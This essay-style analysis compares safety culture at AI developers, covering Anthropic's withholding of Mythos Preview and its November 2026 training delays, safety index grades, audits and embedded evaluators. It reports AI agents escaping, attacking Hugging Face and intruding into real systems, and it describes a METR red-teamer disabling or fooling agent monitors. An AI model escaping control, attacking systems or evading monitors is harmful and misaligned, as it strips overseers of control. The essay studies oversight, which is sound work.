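OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh inconclusive evidence, but it is less clear than Anthropic's about who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI therefore had more room to decide that the product fell short of High, and its choice not to is slightly better evidence of caution than Anthropic's. Britain's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards before launch, so an outsider could confirm that they existed, but the rating was OpenAI's own judgement.

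Both companies still launched their products, so these steps are limited evidence of their willingness to give something up. In February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, a precautionary High rating for cybersecurity on the same reasoning. Assuming the worst whenever tests are unclear is a good rule, and Hudson would expect a competent calculative organisation to follow it well.

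### The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its scaling policy had not required it to restrict the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no test result could have triggered a rule against its release. Anthropic's managers restricted the model because they saw a danger that their formal list did not cover. Their decision meets the criteria of looking beyond the list and acting before a rule required it.

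Anthropic's pass is partly a result of its short list of thresholds, which leaves more opportunities to go beyond them. Cyberattacks are among the most common entries in other developers' frameworks, and OpenAI's would have required safeguards before the release of a model this capable. The evidence of risk was also strong, since the model could find flaws in every major browser and attackers would almost certainly want it.

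Anthropic first had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei later wrote on X, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," as reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). By October, Anthropic judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The restriction could therefore give defenders a head start of only months, though that is valuable if they use the time to repair widely used software.

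Outsiders could verify much of the danger. The partners could confirm and repair the flaws, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. But outsiders could not verify how much revenue Anthropic had given up by restricting the model. A model of this size is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power loses less by restricting access to it. Contractors also used the model without authorisation for about two weeks, so access was less tightly controlled than Anthropic intended.

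### The terms of the November 2026 delays

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several voluntary steps, and news reports soon conflated some of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six-week delay as applying to the release of a finished model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also described a pause in release, although it correctly reported that Anthropic had postponed training. The passages that Johnson (2026) and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quote from the essay show that the steps were separate decisions.

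| Step | Terms | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The first and longest stage of training for the next model moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Pause in releases | No general release of new frontier models, which pushes back some launches | Better filters against misuse |
| Limited internal use | Staff had restricted use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
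| Wait before research use | For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it in research on improving future models' capabilities | None given; it is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause in releases either began after that date or did not cover that model.

In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. The November essay attributes the training delay to a decision to require better alignment and security for the next generation than Anthropic then had. Amodei calls the delay proactive and denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, caused it.

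This denial is narrow. Perhaps no new incident led to the decision, but Anthropic had spent the summer and autumn investigating attacks by its own models, and it knew how weak some of its monitoring had been. Although the delay comes early for the next model, it is a late response to the faults it is supposed to correct.

Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required the later training date, because its clause on delaying development applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. The policy also does not require a wait before research use. The pause in releases is harder to classify, because Amodei refers only to filters against misuse. If he means the filters for biological weapons, which Anthropic promises to maintain, then holding back a model they cannot protect comes close to complying with the policy. If he means filters for cyberattacks, Anthropic again acted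 where it had no threshold.

### What the delays cost

The clearest sacrifice is in staff. Nolan reports that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people can no longer work on making models more capable, and their colleagues would notice if the transfers were in name only.

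Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. It may reflect thorough work, poor security beforehand, or both.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, however, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. It suggests that the later training date will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

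The two assessments measure different things. Anthropic may get its next model six weeks late, which matters commercially. But its researchers keep working in the meantime, so a model started in January can use better methods than one started in November. Neither figure measures how much the delay improved security, which was its stated purpose. If thieves would have stolen the model's weights without the new security, even a delay that barely slows progress could be worthwhile.

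The 14-day wait sounds smaller, but it recurs with every new frontier model. Suppose a new model at Larkfield, the invented developer, makes research *s* times as fast as its predecessor did, and Larkfield waits *w* days before using it. During the wait, researchers complete *w* days' work at the old speed, which would have taken them only *w/s* days with the new model. The next model therefore arrives later by

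delay = *w* − *w/s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*),

provided that building it takes longer than the wait.

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the next one by 14 × (1 − 1/1.5), or about 4.7 days. If each model makes research three times as fast, the delay is 9.3 days. The more Larkfield's models speed up research, the longer the delay, which is why Amodei can call the wait a speed limit. A 60-day wait would delay each model by 20 days at the lower speed and 40 at the higher one.

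Lifland's more detailed model gives similar results. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI able to do all AI research would arrive a median of about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

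Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier. A developer could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none of them advanced the frontier. The developer also has to decide which research is aimed at capabilities, even though work on monitoring or debugging can serve both capabilities and safety.

Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times the 14 days Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. The difference can reasonably be defended, since a law would make every American developer wait equally long, whereas a company that waits alone falls behind. But on that defence, Anthropic chose 14 days according to how far it was willing to fall behind.

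### Commercial motives and outside checks

Anthropic itself chose, defined and announced these steps, and the announcement came less than two weeks after its shares started trading. Critics had already predicted that being a public company would test Anthropic's commitment to safety (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

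The price rise weakens the idea that financial markets punish every precaution, but it does not show that Anthropic delayed training to please investors. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may also have affected the price. If investors like to hear that a company is careful, its managers have a commercial reason to announce a delay, but less reason to make the delay costly.

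A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether anyone can tell this delay from a normal gap in the training cycle. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for the later stages of their training. It could then postpone the next run with little loss and describe the gap as caution. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

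Employees and the embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, are best placed to check. They could compare the November schedule with earlier plans, see where the computing power went and ask transferred staff what they now do. Their confirmation would be much stronger evidence than Amodei's essay. The risk of a lawsuit by investors also makes outright invention less likely, but the description could still be flattering.

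### Comparable steps at OpenAI and Google

The practice of withholding models predates threshold frameworks. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text. Critics suspected a publicity stunt then too. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that at the time.

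OpenAI's September pause was larger in some respects than Anthropic's delays. It stopped work on all of OpenAI's most capable models, while Anthropic's researchers could keep working during the pretraining delay. But OpenAI paused because an agent had just escaped, and if Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic acted with less immediate provocation.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity defenders first, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview six months earlier. By then Google could copy a known method, and its framework already had levels for cyberattacks. The similarity somewhat supports Amodei's belief that one company's precautions spread to others, although Google might have chosen the same method without Anthropic's example.

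### The charge of racing towards the danger

The most fundamental objection is that Anthropic's precautions are small compared with the danger it helps to create. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

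To support its case, the nonprofit charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, so one faction's interests are unlikely to explain the statement. Most of the prominent signatories have not worked at Anthropic, though, and a few run their own AI companies. The number of signatories is evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but weak evidence about how its staff respond to danger. The charge about the promise to pause is easy to confirm from Anthropic's policy.

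The signatories also accuse Anthropic's rivals of racing, but they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. They therefore judge it against its own warnings, a standard that a company could fail even if it were more careful than every competitor. They could not consider the November delays, which Amodei had not yet announced.

Amodei's defence is a strategy called the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition then pushes other companies to adopt them. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits mention it. In an October reply to a critic, Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially, including the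 delay to Mythos and strict biology filters that rivals use as a selling point against Anthropic.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could do so safely.

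Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing others into both. That is a bad trade if even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also accepts that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not leading, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

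RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses a numerical example to argue for continuing. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic would make matters worse by stopping alone. This assumes that Anthropic's participation does not change how fast or carefully its rivals work. Suppose instead that rivals would slow down without Anthropic, raising the chance of a good outcome to 70 per cent, and that Anthropic has only a one-in-three chance of developing advanced AI first. Continuing then gives (1/3 × 80) + (2/3 × 60), or about 67 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 70 per cent from stopping.

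Nobody knows the real numbers, and the November delays reveal little about them. The delays could still make Anthropic's own models safer. If other developers adopted a similar wait, that would be evidence for the idea of a race to the top. If a rival used the six weeks to catch up, that would be evidence for the view that careful companies cannot slow down alone.

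## Observable signs of proactive safety culture, compared across developers

Outsiders can rarely watch people at an AI developer make decisions, so they have to judge its safety culture from the results of those decisions, such as a published search for safety problems, a cancelled training run or a complaint that changed a launch. These results are stronger evidence when a company that only wanted to look careful would be reluctant to produce them.

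### Six signs and how to fake them

The table lists six signs based on the four tests. Searches, stopped work and near-miss reports are the behaviour the tests cover. Influence for staff, protected resources and access for outsiders make that behaviour more likely to last and easier to confirm.

| Sign | Evidence an outsider would need | How a company could fake it | Public today? |
|---|---|---|---|
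| Open-ended searches for unlisted hazards, with published results | What the searchers could see, how long they had, what they found and what changed | Search where little is likely to turn up, or publish only harmless surprises | Rarely; Anthropic published its transcript search, but that looked for a known kind of failure |
| Work stopped on a weak signal | A dated record of the signal, who stopped the work and what it cost | Describe a planned gap or a technical fault as a safety pause | Only when the company volunteers it |
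| Near misses reported before anyone is hurt | A running log with causes and repairs, including embarrassing events | Report many trivial events and leave out serious ones | In scattered documents, with no common register |
| Staff who can raise concerns and change a decision | How many concerns staff raised, what became of them, and which launches changed | Publish a good policy that nobody uses | Anthropic and OpenAI publish policies; nobody publishes results |
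| Safety staff, computing power and authority that survive a deadline | Planned and actual allocations in the weeks before a launch, and who could have said no | Relabel product work as safety work, or return the resources after the launch | Almost never |
| Outside assessors with real access | The terms of access, the limits on publication and a list of what the company withheld | Pick friendly assessors, narrow their questions and redact the rest | Partly, mainly for METR's work |

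How much a sign should count depends on how often a company without the culture would show it too. Suppose an outsider gives Larkfield, the invented developer, a 20 per cent chance of being proactive, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90 per cent of proactive developers and 80 per cent of the others publish a whistleblowing policy, finding one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raises the chance only to about 22 per cent. Now suppose 60 per cent of proactive developers but only 10 per cent of the others could document a launch they delayed because a tester was uneasy. Finding such a document multiplies the odds by six and raises the chance to 60 per cent. If Larkfield could produce no example, the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

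A company can fake a proactive safety culture without meaning to. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes organisations that carry out risk management as an end in itself, after it has lost its connection with reducing risk. Staff at such a company may sincerely believe in their monthly hazard workshop. An outsider therefore needs evidence of what changed because of the workshop, which an attendance list doesn't provide.

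Near misses are especially easy to misread because a company can take the lack of damage as reassurance. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. Its seals had worn in ways the design did not predict, and Feynman argued that surviving this wear before did not guarantee surviving it again. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Developers already report some incidents to METR privately, so part of the evidence for this sign exists, but outsiders see it only through METR.

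It is harder to observe whether staff can change a decision than whether they can complain. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong with a plan. An outsider could at least see whether a developer's best-known internal critics stay and get promoted. Repeated departures are ambiguous, though, because people also leave for better offers.

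### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The most detailed public comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition appeared in July. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began.

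Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F. They used absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by being better than its rivals. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade, which was no higher than C+ for any company.

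| Developer | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | AI-specific protections, out of 10 | Investigation of reports, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | 10 | 3 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 5.6 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | 8 | 2 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

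The last two columns are parts of the whistleblowing score. Anthropic gets full marks for protecting staff who report AI-specific problems, such as a breach of its safety framework or an attempt to deceive outside evaluators. It gets no marks for commitments to acknowledge a report within seven days or to tell the person the outcome within three months. OpenAI gets full marks for both commitments. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, and its score depends on what it told the institute in the survey.

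All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for example by tracking how long investigations take and how many people suffer retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them. Publishing an annual count of safety concerns, and of how many changed a decision, would be among the easiest improvements any developer could make.

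The institute judges reporting culture separately, by what has happened to people who spoke up. Its description of best practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its evidence for this indicator includes no such survey and consists mostly of disputes. Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. A Google engineer claims to have lost a job for protesting against military work, but Google denies the claim. The institute knew of no recent case at Anthropic.

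Few of these disputes involve a tester or engineer who was uneasy about a model, so they provide little evidence of how a company treats weak signals. A company may also have no disputes because its staff are afraid to complain. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. If an expert gave every indicator in the governance domain equal weight, reporting culture would make up a quarter of that domain, which is one of six, or about 4 per cent of the overall grade.

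Some of the experts' criticisms concern decision-making authority. They note that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. xAI has no defined decision-maker. These are facts about documents, but they are useful because a safety team without the authority to block a launch will find it difficult to do so a week before the date.

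A developer's grade can differ widely from its conduct. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly for the range of its tests and its work with outside testers, but the index came out in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts did notice a related weakness. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and they recommended assessing internal risks first. But the trouble in July came from how OpenAI's staff responded to odd behaviour during a test, and the experts were grading which tests the company ran.

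### Audits of the organisation

An auditor with access to private records could examine what the institute could not. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

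Checking most of the six signs would require an audit at the second level or above, because the evidence is in governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. At Larkfield, an auditor could start with the model's deleted log entries. The auditor would collect every message about them, interview the engineer and the manager separately, and establish whether anybody held the release. The auditor would also compare the computing power promised to the safety team for the launch month with the amount it received, to see whether safety work continued under the deadline.

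Brundage and colleagues worry that such audits could turn into a checkbox exercise. They want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of only confirming the company's, and to change an audit's scope as problems emerge. To keep auditors independent, they propose disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between jobs at auditors and AI companies. They also propose that a separate body audit the auditors.

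Brundage and colleagues say auditors can assess governance and safety culture periodically because these change more slowly, with extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. That schedule looks too relaxed for AI companies, where both can change within months. xAI lost most of its founders within a few months, and OpenAI handled an escape in September 2026 very differently from the signs of one in July. A change of leadership or the break-up of a safety team should probably trigger a review as well.

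Lawmakers have begun to consider compulsory audits. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, according to the institute. In July, a bipartisan group of six US House members proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, to be done by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. A security audit would cover only part of what the six signs require.

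### Culture assessment in nuclear power

The nuclear industry assesses safety culture even though it has numerical limits on risk. *Affirmative safety* notes that reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. That figure applies to a plant whose staff maintain the pumps and follow the procedures. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the general point that such calculations usually assume proper maintenance and neglect the discipline needed to keep it up. If operators start skipping inspections, the calculation no longer applies to their plant, and an assessment of safety culture may reveal this before a component fails.

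Assessors who follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach combine documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation of people at work. This matters because each method has a different weakness. For example, staff may write in a questionnaire that they freely challenge their managers, but assessors may then sit through several meetings in which nobody does. Assessors learn more from that mismatch than they would from either source alone.

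AI developers could adopt these methods fairly easily. Their staff make many decisions in chat messages, code reviews and incident tickets, so assessors could work out months later who passed a concern on and where it stopped. Assembling a team of assessors would be harder than in the nuclear industry, where operators can invite experienced people from other plants. An AI company is unlikely to let a rival's engineers read its internal messages.

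A safety culture assessment would also mean less for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant. *Affirmative safety* treats culture as one piece of operational evidence, alongside information security and emergency response, in an argument that risk is below a limit set by regulators. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of core damage frequency, so a good culture assessment would have no such argument to support. Researchers have barely tested whether culture scores predict accidents in any industry, so an assessment would be most useful as a list of specific problems to fix.

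### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing AI has to a resident inspector, though its access has varied a good deal. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received the unredacted text, a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August 2026 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither.

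In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts that the researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have given the attempt away almost immediately. Current models have to reason in writing on hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very difficult to evade the monitors in the same way. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities.

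These exercises are good evidence that a company is willing to look for unknown faults, because it could not choose what the tester would find. METR also used the exercise at Anthropic in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It found that they could plausibly start a small operation of this kind but could not hide a large one from an active investigation.

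On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms are stronger than before. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

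METR's autumn study showed both the value and the limits of such access. It suggested that Anthropic might have crossed its research threshold months before declaring it. METR was free to disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted the evidence, and it published a table of the important items it could and could not discuss, so readers know at least roughly where the gaps are.

None of these studies assesses safety culture. METR examined models, monitors, the company's arguments and the pace of research. An embedded evaluator could notice whether colleagues listen to bad news, but none has so far been asked to report on it.

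*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot act as a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has only such authority as Anthropic could revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

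Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away. The charge that they lack independence is harder to assess. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's case on automated research in May and cast doubt on the company's public position again in November, which an evaluator who wanted only to please Anthropic would not have done. Still, criticising a friendly company's evidence is easier than writing that its managers ignore warnings, as a report on safety culture would have to be able to do.

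OpenAI's case shows the limits of an investigation that cannot compel a developer to cooperate. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, outsiders examined the Hugging Face attack only with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony. Such a body could have asked about the warning signs from May, which OpenAI and the investigators had left out of the agreed questions. It would also need the technical skill to use the records it obtained. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

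### The record of five developers

The next table applies the four tests to the evidence available in early December 2026. It includes Meta for comparison, although almost all the evidence about Meta comes from documents.

| Developer | Looked beyond its list | Acted before a rule required it | Responded to weak signals | Learned without first being harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial pass: paused a research model over behaviour its tests had missed, but has not shown that anyone followed up the agents' message board in May 2026 | Fail before the sycophantic update and the Hugging Face attack; pass for the pause in September 2026 | Fail: overruled uneasy testers in 2025, and resumed tests in July 2026 without knowing why agents were cooperating | Fail in April 2025 and July 2026; pass in September 2026, after an escape with no reported damage |
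| Anthropic | Pass for restricting Mythos Preview over cyberattacks; partial pass for searching its transcripts after OpenAI's news | Pass: restricted Mythos Preview, and delayed training in November 2026 | Mixed: discarded three days of training over odd notes, but left records of its models' attacks unread | Fail over four intrusions into real systems; pass over the gap in its biology filters |
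| Google DeepMind | Partial pass: added evasion of oversight before European rules applied | Partial pass: raised its security standard and added lower capability levels, but published late in 2025 | Unclear: studied the automation of its research, but has not publicly followed up its chief's remark | Partial pass: published sooner after criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| xAI | No evidence: the hazards it added in 2026 follow the European Code | Fail: restricted its image tools only under pressure from regulators | Fail: Grok's failure in May 2025 did not prevent the one in July | Fail: changed course after public harm, twice |
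| Meta | On paper only: its framework promises workshops on new risks | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

No developer clearly passes on responding to weak signals, and OpenAI's record may be worse than the table suggests. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to this kind of incident. This evidence is second-hand, and a general warning about training is less useful to a manager than an agent's note on a server, but it would be another signal the company had received.

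Much of the best behaviour came after a shock. OpenAI's September pause came two months after its own disaster, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because of what had happened at OpenAI. Companies can be very attentive while they are still alarmed. Hudson's "chronic unease" means being just as attentive in a quiet year. None of the leading developers has had a quiet year since these episodes, so none has had the chance to demonstrate it.

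Anthropic does better at acting before a rule requires it than at responding to weak signals. A chief executive and a few colleagues can restrict a model or postpone a training run within days, but responding to a weak signal requires an engineer to recognise something odd, a place to report it, a colleague with time to read the report and somebody with the power to stop the work. Anthropic's leaders were cautious about Mythos Preview in April 2026, while nobody was reading the transcripts of an outside company's tests. Announcements by senior managers are therefore weak evidence about the rest of the organisation.

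OpenAI's row varies more by date and team. Some staff paused one research model that summer, while others working under the same framework let ExploitGym continue. This suggests that local habits mattered more than policy, and that an assessor who visited only one team could misjudge the company.

Google DeepMind earned its partial passes mainly through what it has published. Meta promises in its framework to search for new dangers, but no public episode shows how it responds when it finds one. Sharing internal models with METR is the best sign of openness Meta has given. xAI's row is the most consistent, partly because so many of its failures were public.

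### How disclosure distorts the ranking

A company that looks for trouble and reports it will seem to have more trouble. The number of near misses that outsiders read about is roughly

published near misses = near misses that occur × share noticed × share disclosed.

Suppose Larkfield has 10 near misses in a year, notices 90 per cent of them and discloses 90 per cent of those. The public reads about eight. A careless rival has 30, notices 40 per cent and discloses 10 per cent of those, so the public reads about one. Ranking the two companies by published incidents would make the rival look much safer.

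Anthropic's own disclosures make its row look worse. The public knows about the unread transcripts and the gap in the biology filters because Anthropic disclosed them. METR could find fault with the February risk report only because Anthropic wrote it and submitted it for review.

One possible correction is to count only the episodes that would have become public anyway, such as Grok's posts, the sycophantic update and the intrusion at Hugging Face. This would remove from Anthropic's record the attacks that even the victims had not noticed. It would also have to remove the three days of discarded training, since the evidence for that comes from Anthropic too. Ignoring the failures a company discloses while crediting the good conduct it reports would reward selective disclosure.

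In the Future of Life Institute's index, a company that discloses nothing about its whistleblowing policy scores zero for that policy. But nondisclosure can also help a company, because it may leave no recorded cases of retaliation. The experts disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no such cases on record and little else to judge.

A fairer comparison would put the same questions to every developer, with the same access and for the same period. METR's Frontier Risk Report did this for agents at four companies. An assessor could do something similar for weak signals by drawing 20 alerts at random from each company's records and tracing what staff did about each one. The draw should be random because a company asked for examples will offer its best. If staff properly followed up only half of all alerts, the chance that all 20 would look well handled is about one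 in a million (0.5 to the power of 20). If they followed up 90 per cent, it is about 12 per cent. So 20 alerts are enough to expose a badly neglected system, though even a good company should expect one or two of them to show poor follow-up.
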